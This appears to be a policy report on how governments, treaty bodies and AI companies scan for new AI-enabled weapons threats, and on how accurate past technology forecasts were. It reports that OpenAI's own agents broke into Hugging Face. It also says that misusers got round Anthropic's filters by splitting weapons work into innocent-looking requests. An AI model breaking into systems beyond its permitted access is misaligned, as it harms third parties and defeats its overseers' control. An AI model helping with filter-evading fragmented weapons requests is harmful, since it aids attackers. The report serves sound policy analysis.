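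Inviting researchers to speak can itself lead to a warning, because many of them don't work on weapons and often start to think about how someone might misuse their research only when they prepare their talks. This is how a drug-design company came to report in 2021 that its software could also propose toxic molecules. A keyword search could not have found this earlier, because the company had not done the work.

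The method depends on the organisers knowing whom to invite and on the speakers being honest. A firm with a commercially valuable discovery may prefer to say little about its dangers. The conference also has no authority to make anyone act, although the relevant officials may attend. By March 2026, Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026) listed export controls as one of its subjects alongside the two treaties. That could make the discussions more useful, because a government can often restrict the sale of a machine sooner than nearly 200 countries can agree on how to apply a treaty.

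### Who has to act on a warning?

The people who write these reports can rarely do what they recommend.

| Body | Main sources | Who receives the results | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Science and Technology Organization | Its own research, surveys of scientists, published strategies | NATO's leaders and the public | 32 member governments |
| Office of Net Assessment | Commissioned studies, foreign military writing | The US defense secretary | The secretary and Congress |
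| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Research and workshops that it pays for | Pentagon officials and the armed forces | Partly the agency itself |
| OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board | Expert talks and its members' knowledge | The OPCW's Director-General, then its member states | The Director-General and member states |
| Spiez Convergence | Invited researchers | Officials, scientists and the public | Governments |

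The OPCW's handling of AI shows how long this can take. The board noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012. In 2018 it devoted a section of a report to big data and AI, and recommended that the organisation continue to assess them. In 2023 it recommended close monitoring of AI in chemistry. In its 2026 report it again recommended monitoring, and also advised the organisation to seek staff with expertise in AI. Meanwhile, the OPCW held meetings on AI, which are easier to arrange than new posts: a workshop in 2022, a meeting of experts in April 2024 and a conference for 190 people that October.

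The OPCW's Director-General comments on the board's reports in a note to the Executive Council, the group of member states that oversees the organisation. OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) is an example. Governments can then support the board's advice, though this does not commit anyone to funding it. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, for instance, welcomed the board's recommendations on emerging technologies.

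NATO has a similar problem. NATO says its new science strategy takes account of the report's six macro trends, so the report has had some effect on how the alliance organises research. But member governments still buy most of the equipment. A defence minister who reads that biological weapons may become much more dangerous by 2045 would have to pay for preparations out of this year's budget, and will probably have left office long before 2045.

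Sometimes nobody understands the report well enough to use it. Arnold and Mauroni, who both have long experience of American policy on chemical and biological weapons, argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026) that policymakers don't know enough technical language to ask the right questions, while specialists don't understand the politics well enough to supply the right data. Speakers at UNIDIR's August 2026 meeting likewise thought scientific advice has an effect only after someone has translated it for diplomats, and recommended short papers and informal briefings. They also said a report that records its authors' disagreements is often more useful than one that hides them. Dalkey's experiments with Delphi panels support this view, since agreement made his groups look more accurate than they were.

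A unit with money can skip some of these steps. The Pentagon set up its research agency, DARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union surprised the United States by launching the first satellite. DARPA's programme managers can propose an idea and, once the agency approves it, pay laboratories and companies to test it, stopping if the early results are poor. They can then rely on experiments instead of arguing about whether an idea is plausible, at least when it is safe and legal to test.

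Units also have a financial reason to exaggerate threats. Arnold and Mauroni complain that American offices stretch their remits to please politicians, and that the vague word "biothreat" lets them spend defence money on natural disease outbreaks. The Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, so preparations for each additional imagined weapon must come out of the same money. Preparing a little for all of them may leave soldiers less well protected against existing weapons.

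### What the United States has closed

Arnold and Mauroni list a series of cuts, most of them to bodies that brought technical experts and policymakers together.

| Body or activity | What happened |
|---|---|
| Annual report on programmes to counter the spread of unconventional weapons | Congress ended it in 2013 |
| Threat Reduction Advisory Committee, which advised the Defense Threat Reduction Agency | The Pentagon closed it in 2019 |
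| Annual symposia on countering weapons of mass destruction | US Strategic Command hosted them from 2008 to 2017; they lost momentum after another command took over the subject, and ended after 2023 |
| University of Maryland database on non-state groups and unconventional weapons | The government stopped funding it in 2024 |
| Air Force Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies | Closed in 2025 |
| National Defense University's centre on weapons of mass destruction | The university shrank it and moved it into another institute |
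| Specialist offices in the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the intelligence agencies | The Trump administration has taken steps to shrink or abolish them |

The symposia may be the most relevant loss. Policy and technical officials used them to discuss urgent problems and recommend action to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which helps decide what military capabilities the Pentagon should put first. A warning could reach people who influenced spending. Workshops still take place, and *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises one held at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in March 2026. It brought together people from government, the armed forces, universities and companies, but a workshop doesn't automatically have a route into military planning.

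Arnold and Mauroni think the cuts have left the debate to people who know more about AI or biology than about weapons. They consider many of the resulting scenarios possible but not plausible, and want officials to give more weight to historical data and to weapons that states have now, such as the chemical agent Russia has used in Ukraine.

They make a good case that someone has to sift the ideas, but don't show that any of the closed bodies spotted a threat that others missed. Mauroni also used to direct the Air Force centre on the list, so he has some personal stake in the argument. They go too far when they say that threats from unconventional weapons have not become more complex or dangerous. The attack plans that American investigators got from chatbots in 2026 are a reason to keep looking, although they don't prove that terrorists could carry them out.

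### New bodies since 2025

Government institutes that test AI models have taken on some of this work. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States reorganised its own as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both announcements emphasised cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which are already recognised threats. The institutes' access to new models could also help them notice an unfamiliar danger, if their staff have time to look for one.

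Companies have set up advisory groups too. Arnold and Mauroni welcome the council of former national security officials that Anthropic announced in 2025, but would like it to include experts on biological weapons. A new NATO committee on "Technology and Science Incubation" was due to start in 2025, according to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2024 NATO STO Highlights*.

The Global Partnership, a G7-led group that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, made the proposal that deals most directly with the gap between warning and action. Canada used its 2025 presidency to start identifying technologies that might help or hinder this work. Wilton Park's *The good, the bad and the actionable* acknowledges that people had long recognised the threats but had done little to develop effective programmes in response.

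Wilton Park's *Developing Shared Awareness and Risk Management* (2025) describes a June 2025 meeting where participants discussed a permanent network for regular, if not continuous, horizon scanning. The results would feed into a shared risk assessment to help the Global Partnership's members decide what to work on first. The network would also tell companies, from start-ups to the largest technology firms, who is trying to acquire such weapons and how. It would report to governments that already pay for projects to secure dangerous materials.

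## What have exercises about AI and new weapons found, and who used the results?

Probably the best-known result in this field came from an invitation to speak at the 2021 meeting in the Spiez Convergence series. The organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to discuss how someone might misuse that kind of AI. Its scientists had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but they later wrote that the thought of misuse "had never struck us".

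The scientists began with a thought experiment and then ran their own software. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that passed the threshold they had set for predicted toxicity and other properties. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the software predicted that they would be more toxic than publicly known agents. The company published the results in 2022 but withheld details of the method. Its scientists didn't make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could.

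The main objection is based on that gap. In *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that drug-design software was open to misuse and thought it had been for a long time, but he considered it very unlikely that a molecule from such a list would ever become a real threat. He argued that no software could reliably judge whether a molecule was practical and affordable to make in quantity, which is where many promising medicines fail. A chemical weapon also needs physical properties that toxicity predictions don't cover. He saw little demand for new nerve agents because the old ones are lethal enough, using a known agent makes it easier to deny responsibility, and existing antidotes would work on new ones too.

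He acknowledged that attackers would want an agent that escaped detection or needed no controlled ingredients, but said the models of the time didn't help with that. His argument about motives has probably aged better than his argument about software, given what the OPCW's group on AI concluded four years later about the design of toxic chemicals.

The experiment identified people few had thought of as a risk, those who use AI to find drugs. The category of threat was not new, since chemical weapons are more than a century old. The company said it was one of many hundreds using AI to find drugs, and it knew of no recent papers in its field that discussed this danger. It was also the first to act on the result, promising to restrict access to its own models. It suggested a hotline for reporting suspicious work and better ethical training for science students. Von Csefalvay thought such measures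 would hinder honest chemists without stopping a determined government.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

An earlier workshop, held in Oxford in February 2017, covered AI as a whole rather than one company's software. Miles Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it. In 2018, they and 24 co-authors from universities, companies and think tanks published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered technologies that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, and sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political ones.

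Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change threats in three ways. It would make existing attacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out against more targets. It would make some new attacks possible, because attackers could use AI for tasks people couldn't do themselves or exploit weaknesses in defenders' AI systems. And it would make the typical attack more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace.

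In one of the report's scenarios, an assassin hides a bomb in an ordinary cleaning robot. The robot joins the others at a finance ministry and sweeps the floors until it recognises the minister's face. Bombs, assassinations and face recognition were all familiar by 2018, but combining them lets the killer act from elsewhere without knowing the minister's schedule. Most of the report's physical threats similarly add AI to a weapon that people already understood. Attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting the data they learn from, could more plausibly be called a new category. However, researchers had already demonstrated several of these attacks, so the workshop was making them known outside computer science.

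The report's readers are easier to identify than its effects. Two months after it came out, a House of Lords committee recommended that applicants for public money for AI research should have to show that they had thought about misuse. The committee had taken evidence from many other people, so its recommendation can't be credited to the report alone. Some of the report's influence may have come through its authors' careers. Brundage went to work on policy at OpenAI, and two of his co-authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, helped to found Anthropic. Both companies later wrote policies on which dangerous abilities to test for.

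### What 272 experts thought in 2025

In the largest recent exercise, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how bad each danger might be. They ran a three-round Delphi panel between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed every round. The panel was more than three times as large as the one in RAND's 1964 study.

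The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, then that they took practical and cost-effective precautions. Between rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons behind them.

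| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" meant people deliberately using AI to develop or use weapons, including malicious software. "Dangerous capabilities" meant abilities of the AI itself, such as deception or weapons design, that might cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or a system pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either category.

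An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. These alarming numbers are therefore not estimates of the chance that a new weapon will kill a million people. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if it cost about ten times the 10 billion dollars that the White House estimated for the 2017 Russian attack that hit Maersk. The averages don't show how much of the 21 percent refers to deaths and how much to money.

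The definition also makes it hard to compare the panel with earlier forecasting tournaments, whose participants gave probabilities of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. In one tournament, an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe. The different threshold must explain some of the gap. The choice of panelists may explain part of the rest. They were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than other experts are.

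The panel also disagreed most about the extremes. Two panels could both average 21 percent, one because everybody said about 21 percent and the other because a fifth were nearly certain and the rest thought it almost impossible. These results would call for different responses, since the second panel would need to find out what the worried fifth knew.

The organisers fixed the 24 risks in advance, so the panel could only rank them, not suggest unfamiliar weapons. Some of the same researchers had earlier collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted most of them into these categories. That gave the panel the kind of map that Sackman wanted, but it showed only dangers that people had already written about. All weapons also fell under one heading, from a government's autonomous weapons programme to a lone attacker with ordinary software, so a defence ministry can't use the figures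 to choose between, say, protection against drones and protection against germs. Saeri and colleagues kept the categories broad because splitting them further would have exhausted their volunteers.

When all participants were asked to name their three greatest concerns from the 24 risks, they chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, but only 26.8 percent did so. The experts thought that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for dealing with the risks. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, although the researchers say it did not influence the results. A bank has good reason to want such a list, since finance was among the sectors that the panel considered most vulnerable.

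### RAND Europe asks for fewer stories

A much smaller meeting looked at biological weapons in more depth. RAND Europe and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, brought together about 25 experts from government, industry and research during the 2025 AI summit in Paris. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, the experts filled in questionnaires beforehand and then held three sessions, on risk thresholds, research priorities and ways of working together.

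The group discussed a known class of weapon and named no new one. It wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable signs of danger. It strongly supported "if-then" rules, in which a particular trigger leads to a response agreed in advance. For instance, if tests show that a model gives beginners substantial help with a dangerous task, the developer must limit who can use it.

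If-then rules suit only dangers that people have already described, because the "if" has to specify the danger. Several AI developers had already built their safety policies around such rules by the time of the workshop, so on this point it mainly endorsed what they were doing. The participants' eight proposals also included scenario planning, international standards, safe places to run tests and "coalitions of the willing" that would not have to wait for every country to agree.

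Of these exercises, only the 2018 report and the scan of military AI and human enhancement, which raised the idea of hacking soldiers' implants, have some claim to have named a new category. The drug company found a new route to an old weapon, the Delphi panel ranked known dangers, and the Paris group discussed how to manage one of them. There may still be new categories to find, since most of the organisers had asked for something else.

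### What people have been caught doing

AI companies can see some of what their customers attempt, which provides a rough check on the threats these exercises predict. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six that involved conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

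Schneier discussed the Yemeni case. The cell wanted a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It test-fired a rocket, but the test apparently failed, because members returned within hours to ask Anthropic's model, Claude, to help work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service.

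| Where | What the users wanted from the model |
|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles |
| China | Plans and a sales proposal for a system to stop torpedoes |
| China | Software for choosing which air defences to jam or attack first |
| China | Information about foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of small exploding drones |
| Russia | Help with buying goods for defence customers despite export controls |

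All six concern known kinds of weapon. The drone swarm is the closest to something new, because its designers meant it to pick out targets, including people, and explode without waiting for a human decision. They had tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. But Brundage and colleagues had written about drone swarms in 2018, and diplomats had been discussing weapons that choose their own targets since 2014. AI mostly sped up these groups' engineering and paperwork. The Chinese torpedo group, for example, had Claude play a hostile expert who criticised successive drafts of its proposal.

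Anthropic also described five cases in biology. Two involved designing toxins or venom-like molecules on a computer, which is fairly close to the misuse that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had warned about. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The same research might lead to a painkiller or a poison, so the company often couldn't be sure of its purpose, even with access to the conversations.

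Someone could be working on a new kind of weapon without appearing in these cases. Anthropic can only monitor its own users, and it chose the cases it thought most notable. More importantly, its filters are designed to detect kinds of work that people have already specified. A filter trained to detect work on missile guidance may well miss a project whose parts don't resemble any familiar weapon. Several of these groups also split their work into small, innocent-looking requests, which would make an unfamiliar project even harder to detect.

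The cases changed what Anthropic tests. The company said that conventional weapons work was one of several new kinds of misuse it had identified since its previous report in November 2025. It responded with new filters for explosives and weapons development. Its researchers also published tests of whether models can locate people from small pieces of information and design drones to hit a moving target. People could think of drones and missiles without a workshop, but developers had given them less attention because their policies concentrated on weapons that might kill thousands of people at once. Cases involving real customers drew attention to these other weapons.

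### OpenAI's competition for bad ideas

In late 2023, OpenAI set up a Preparedness team to deal with catastrophic risks and opened a public contest to help the team find dangers it had missed. The *Preparedness Challenge* told entrants to imagine that they were malicious and had unrestricted access to OpenAI's models, and to describe "the most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse". OpenAI would give up to ten winners $25,000 each in credit for using its models and look for recruits among the best entrants.

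Hundreds of people entered OpenAI's contest, in half a dozen languages. The company graded entries on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage. The best entries included working demonstrations and explained why AI would do better than existing tools. OpenAI published nine of the ten winning ideas, including setting off a financial crisis in an important country, finding people to blackmail, interfering with patients' medicines, endangering aircraft, and running ransomware attacks at a larger scale.

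A security official would have recognised most of these ideas. Several are crimes, and they are new mainly in their choice of target or in how much of the work AI would do. The ideas could still help a company decide what to test, and OpenAI said that the contest had revealed new types of risk. It did not say which ideas it then tested.

About 70 percent of the entrants emphasised persuasion, meaning the use of AI to radicalise people, divide them or influence their politics. This figure may partly reflect the instructions. OpenAI had suggested that people consider the categories in its announcement, and the first was "individualized persuasion", so many entrants may simply have started at the top of the list. The organisers of a horizon scan would probably have treated these entries as too familiar and looked for surprises among the rest.

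The contest was part of OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns". Aleksander Madry, who led the team, described these to the US Senate as risks the company might not yet realise it should be tracking. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to run this search continually. Staff would follow new research, watch for misuse, and keep considering whether the framework needed another risk category and how to grade its severity.

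In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry said that even very clever people sitting in a room would never think of some of these risks, and that the company would learn about them by releasing models carefully and seeing what people did. Anthropic's experience with missile builders gives his view some support. But learning this way requires the first attempts to be visible and to fail or do limited harm, which nobody can count on with a weapon.

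### Which categories survived

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework replaced the section on unknown unknowns with a description of a "holistic risk assessment", which drew on the company's own research and on advice from outside experts and the US government. The company would review its categories periodically, or when it learned something significant. The list of categories changed a good deal over three years.

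| OpenAI document | Areas of risk |
|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy; a search for "unknown unknowns" |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself; five further areas for research, including nuclear and radiological threats |
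| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

None of the areas OpenAI added to its framework in 2025 resembles a published winner of the contest. OpenAI also removed persuasion, the entrants' favourite, and said it would address the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that outside researchers criticised the change, and that one said the company appeared to be "shifting its approach".

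A year later, OpenAI returned to the subject, now called harmful manipulation, in a document showing how it met its legal obligations in California and Europe. The European code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess. In this case, the regulator's list seems to have had more effect than hundreds of contest entries.

The 2025 framework still includes new threats within the areas it covers. A model reaches the "critical" level if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, such as a highly dangerous biological agent unlike known ones. This is a useful safeguard because a new germ could be far worse than a known one, but it would not apply to a weapon that wasn't biological, chemical or digital.

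In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its Astra model had come close to the critical level for cyberattacks, a danger on OpenAI's list since 2023. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

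### Do other developers search any harder?

OpenAI's score of zero for finding unknown risks was typical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewers from the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' policies, and none got more than 10 percent in this area. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 mentioned that adversarial testing might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones. No company described a process designed to find dangers outside its existing categories.

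Because the scores cover only written commitments, Anthropic got no credit for the research on open-ended adversarial testing that it published in 2022. The review also predates the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI took its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop theirs. But the same twelve policies also scored 10 percent or less on using the results of adversarial testing to update the company's understanding of how harm might happen. If a tester found something new, most of the policies would not require anyone to act on it.

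Meta came closest to a structured exercise. It started by listing catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, then worked out the chains of events that could lead to each one. For every outcome, it wrote a threat scenario and listed the abilities a model would need to make it happen. In one scenario, an attacker uses AI to fully automate a break-in to a well-defended company network, from getting in to stealing the company's secrets, and does it quickly or for much less than criminals would charge. Among other abilities, the model would need to solve difficult hacking exercises as reliably as a professional, which Meta can test.

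This is much like a pre-mortem. It makes a vague fear testable, which is probably why Meta scored highest for this kind of analysis, at 41 percent. xAI came second with 31 percent, having published the main steps in a scenario about biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework helped shape its own criteria for choosing which risks to track.

The approach misses any outcome that Meta's staff leave off the list, because nobody writes a scenario for it. And because Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios, a dangerous ability that a competitor's model already had might not count.

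Some companies say they left out certain threats for lack of evidence. Cohere omitted radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that copies itself, saying that studies of these dangers were methodologically immature. That is a defensible way to spend a small safety budget. But the same standard would exclude almost all new weapons, because good studies come only after someone has taken an idea seriously.

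### Europe makes the search a duty

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further than any of these policies. Under the AI Act, companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and signing the code is one way to show compliance. The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

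Signatories must also compile, for each model, a list of further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must consider what they know about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents, as well as information from outside the company. The code's suggestions for gathering that information include literature reviews, forecasts of general trends and panels of experts, so a company could use a horizon scan or a Delphi panel to meet part of its obligation. The company must then decide which of the listed risks are systemic and write scenarios for those. Its tests should include some open-ended ones meant to reveal unexpected behaviour.

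In principle, this is the step that most companies' own policies lacked. A new kind of weapon would clearly count as a risk to public security, even if it resembled none of the four named dangers. In practice, a company could meet the requirement with a quick meeting and a short list, because the code gives much more detail about what the search must take into account than about how thorough it must be. Outsiders will also struggle to judge the results, because companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary.

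California's law is narrower. It requires large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks, but its definition of catastrophic risk covers only expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and models that escape their developer's control. The definition probably wouldn't cover the use of AI to design another kind of weapon, even one that could kill many people.

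The European duty also binds companies differently. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, whose threat scenarios had scored best, refused to sign. It still has to assess systemic risks under the AI Act, but it can choose how to show that it has done so.

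## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

The recent exercises on AI and weapons are too new to score. The 2025 Delphi panel gave probabilities for 2030, and several items on the scan of military AI and human enhancement are expected to be more than ten years away. To judge this kind of work, researchers have checked the accuracy of older forecasts. Only a few such studies cover forecasts more than ten years ahead, and their results range from 14 to 76 percent correct. Much of that gap comes from differences in how the studies scored the forecasts.

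### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected books of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial experience rate each one from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant that it might still happen, and 5 meant "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the predictions had an average rating of 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

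The judges gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and many uses for lasers. The four forecasts they rated worst were human hibernation for months, human hibernation for days, nuclear explosives for mining and other uses, and cheap, reasonably effective missile defence from the ground.

When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80 percent of those on computers and communications had come true. In every other field, including defence, the figure was 50 percent or less. He attributed the difference to the fact that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. There was no such trend for hibernation. By the same reasoning, a weapon that depends on cheaper computing should be easier to foresee than one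 that needs a discovery in chemistry or physics.

It is hard to say whether 45 percent is a good score. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that nobody polled other experts on the same items in 1967, so the score can't be compared with theirs. But it is well below what Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They would have bet on a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means a probability of between 17 and 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they thought each item on the main list was more than 83 percent likely. If so, they expected at least 83 of the 100 to happen, and about 45 did.

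Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Disillusionment isn't a measure of accuracy, and some of it may have been about how the organisers ran the study, but people aren't usually eager to criticise their own predictions.

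### Military technology for 2020

The most relevant study for weapons, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), has a much more encouraging result. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, looked for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020. They chose a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the output of a US Army project, and a novel by Ralph Peters, who was an Army intelligence officer when he wrote it. From these they took 81 statements, for example that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous targets on the ground.

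Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement was entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built the system and proved it in tests, put it on sale, or started using it, even experimentally. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to whoever knew the subject best, rather than averaging the scores. The average for all 81 statements was 0.76.

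| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and other ways of collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in plain view | 0.50 |

The top three rows, which concern information, average 0.87, while the other four average 0.65. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Albright found the same pattern in forecasts made about 30 years earlier by different people.

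The lowest score is partly due to forecasts that contradict each other. O'Hanlon wrote that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms, while Peters's novel put both on aircraft. These forecasts account for four of the nine statements in the bottom row, and they can't all be right, so the row could not have scored close to 1.

Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeated the result for a NATO audience, putting the accuracy of such forecasts at "76% or better", depending on the definition. The "or better" comes from two looser measures in the original study. Accuracy is 81 percent if statements need only be at least half true, and 89 percent if they need only have pointed to a field where research has advanced and is still active. By the second measure, a 1967 forecast that fusion power stations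 would be running by 2000 would count as accurate.

Even the strictest of the three measures requires only that a system exist. In 1966 the US Army's top civilian told Congress that all the major engineering problems of missile defence had been solved. The Army opened one site in 1975 and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it would work against a large attack. A forecast of that site would have scored 1 on Kott and Perconti's scale. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes both this case and the rail gun, which uses electricity instead of explosives. The US Navy spent about $500 million on the rail gun over 15 years and gave up in 2021. It had fired the gun successfully in tests but never solved problems such as the rapid wear of its barrel.

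Lin picked technologies that had disappointed, so his examples don't give a failure rate. Kott and Perconti also have a fair argument for their rule, which is that whether an army buys something depends on budgets and wars as well as on the technology. A tested system could go into production quickly if a war broke out. But anyone planning a defence would want to know whether a weapon will be useful, and the 76 percent figure doesn't measure that.

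Kott and Perconti also left out everything nuclear, chemical or biological, along with anything too sensitive to check from open sources. Weapons of mass destruction are the main concern in most of the exercises on AI.

### How a forecast can pass one test and fail another

Kott and Perconti note that their result is far higher than that of *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which found that only 14 percent of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. But Fye and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a forecast as a success only if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast period.

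Suppose that in 2000 someone forecast a new kind of sensor for 2020. Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as correct only if the sensor appeared between 2014 and 2026, which is within six years of the forecast date, or 30 percent of the 20-year period. If the sensor appeared in 2010, they would count the forecast as wrong because it was off by ten years. Kott and Perconti would give it the full score because the sensor existed by 2020.

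| Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations for 2000 | Eight judges rated it a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| 18 forecasts about mental health care, made in 1981 | The development happened by 2011, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | A working system existed somewhere | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues' forecasts more than ten years ahead | The event came close to the predicted date | 14% |

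The mental health study is small, but it is the only one in the table with an obvious standard of comparison. The forecasters expected nine of the 18 developments to happen and nine not to, and were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about one time in 20, so the forecasters probably had some foresight.

Fye and colleagues also found that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, are better at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to give dates that were too late as too early. The first finding fits RAND's 1964 panel, whose dates were less reliable than its list. It also suggests having a panel name the possible weapons and someone else estimate the dates from any available data on costs and performance. There won't be such data for a weapon that nobody has thought of.

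### Why old forecasts are hard to mark

Muehlhauser returned to the subject three years later in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the American funder Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He looked at the studies by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti, and paid for a follow-up to the Fye study. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them.

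Some long-range forecasts are hard to judge because their wording is vague. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how often a forecast has to be right to be reliable. Another was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which leaves unclear whether a machine that could only pass an IQ test would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to check. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong, though not by much.

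Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the count depends on where each city's boundaries are drawn. Forecasts about weapons are much harder to check because of secrecy.

Old forecasts also seldom come with probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed to be 50 percent sure of each, but very overconfident if they claimed 90 percent. Kott and Perconti couldn't distinguish between these cases because they removed the qualifications from the forecasts. If a writer had said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, Kott and Perconti changed it to say that the technology would be available by then. They also had to ignore O'Hanlon's long discussion of his uncertainties.

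Accuracy also depends on how hard the forecasts were, because anyone can score well by predicting things that are nearly certain. One of the 81 military statements was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, and the US Army had already used laser-guided artillery shells in the 1991 Gulf War. To find out how much the forecasters knew, someone would have had to put the same statements to ordinary well-informed people in the 1990s, or extend existing trends, and see how often that gave the right answer.

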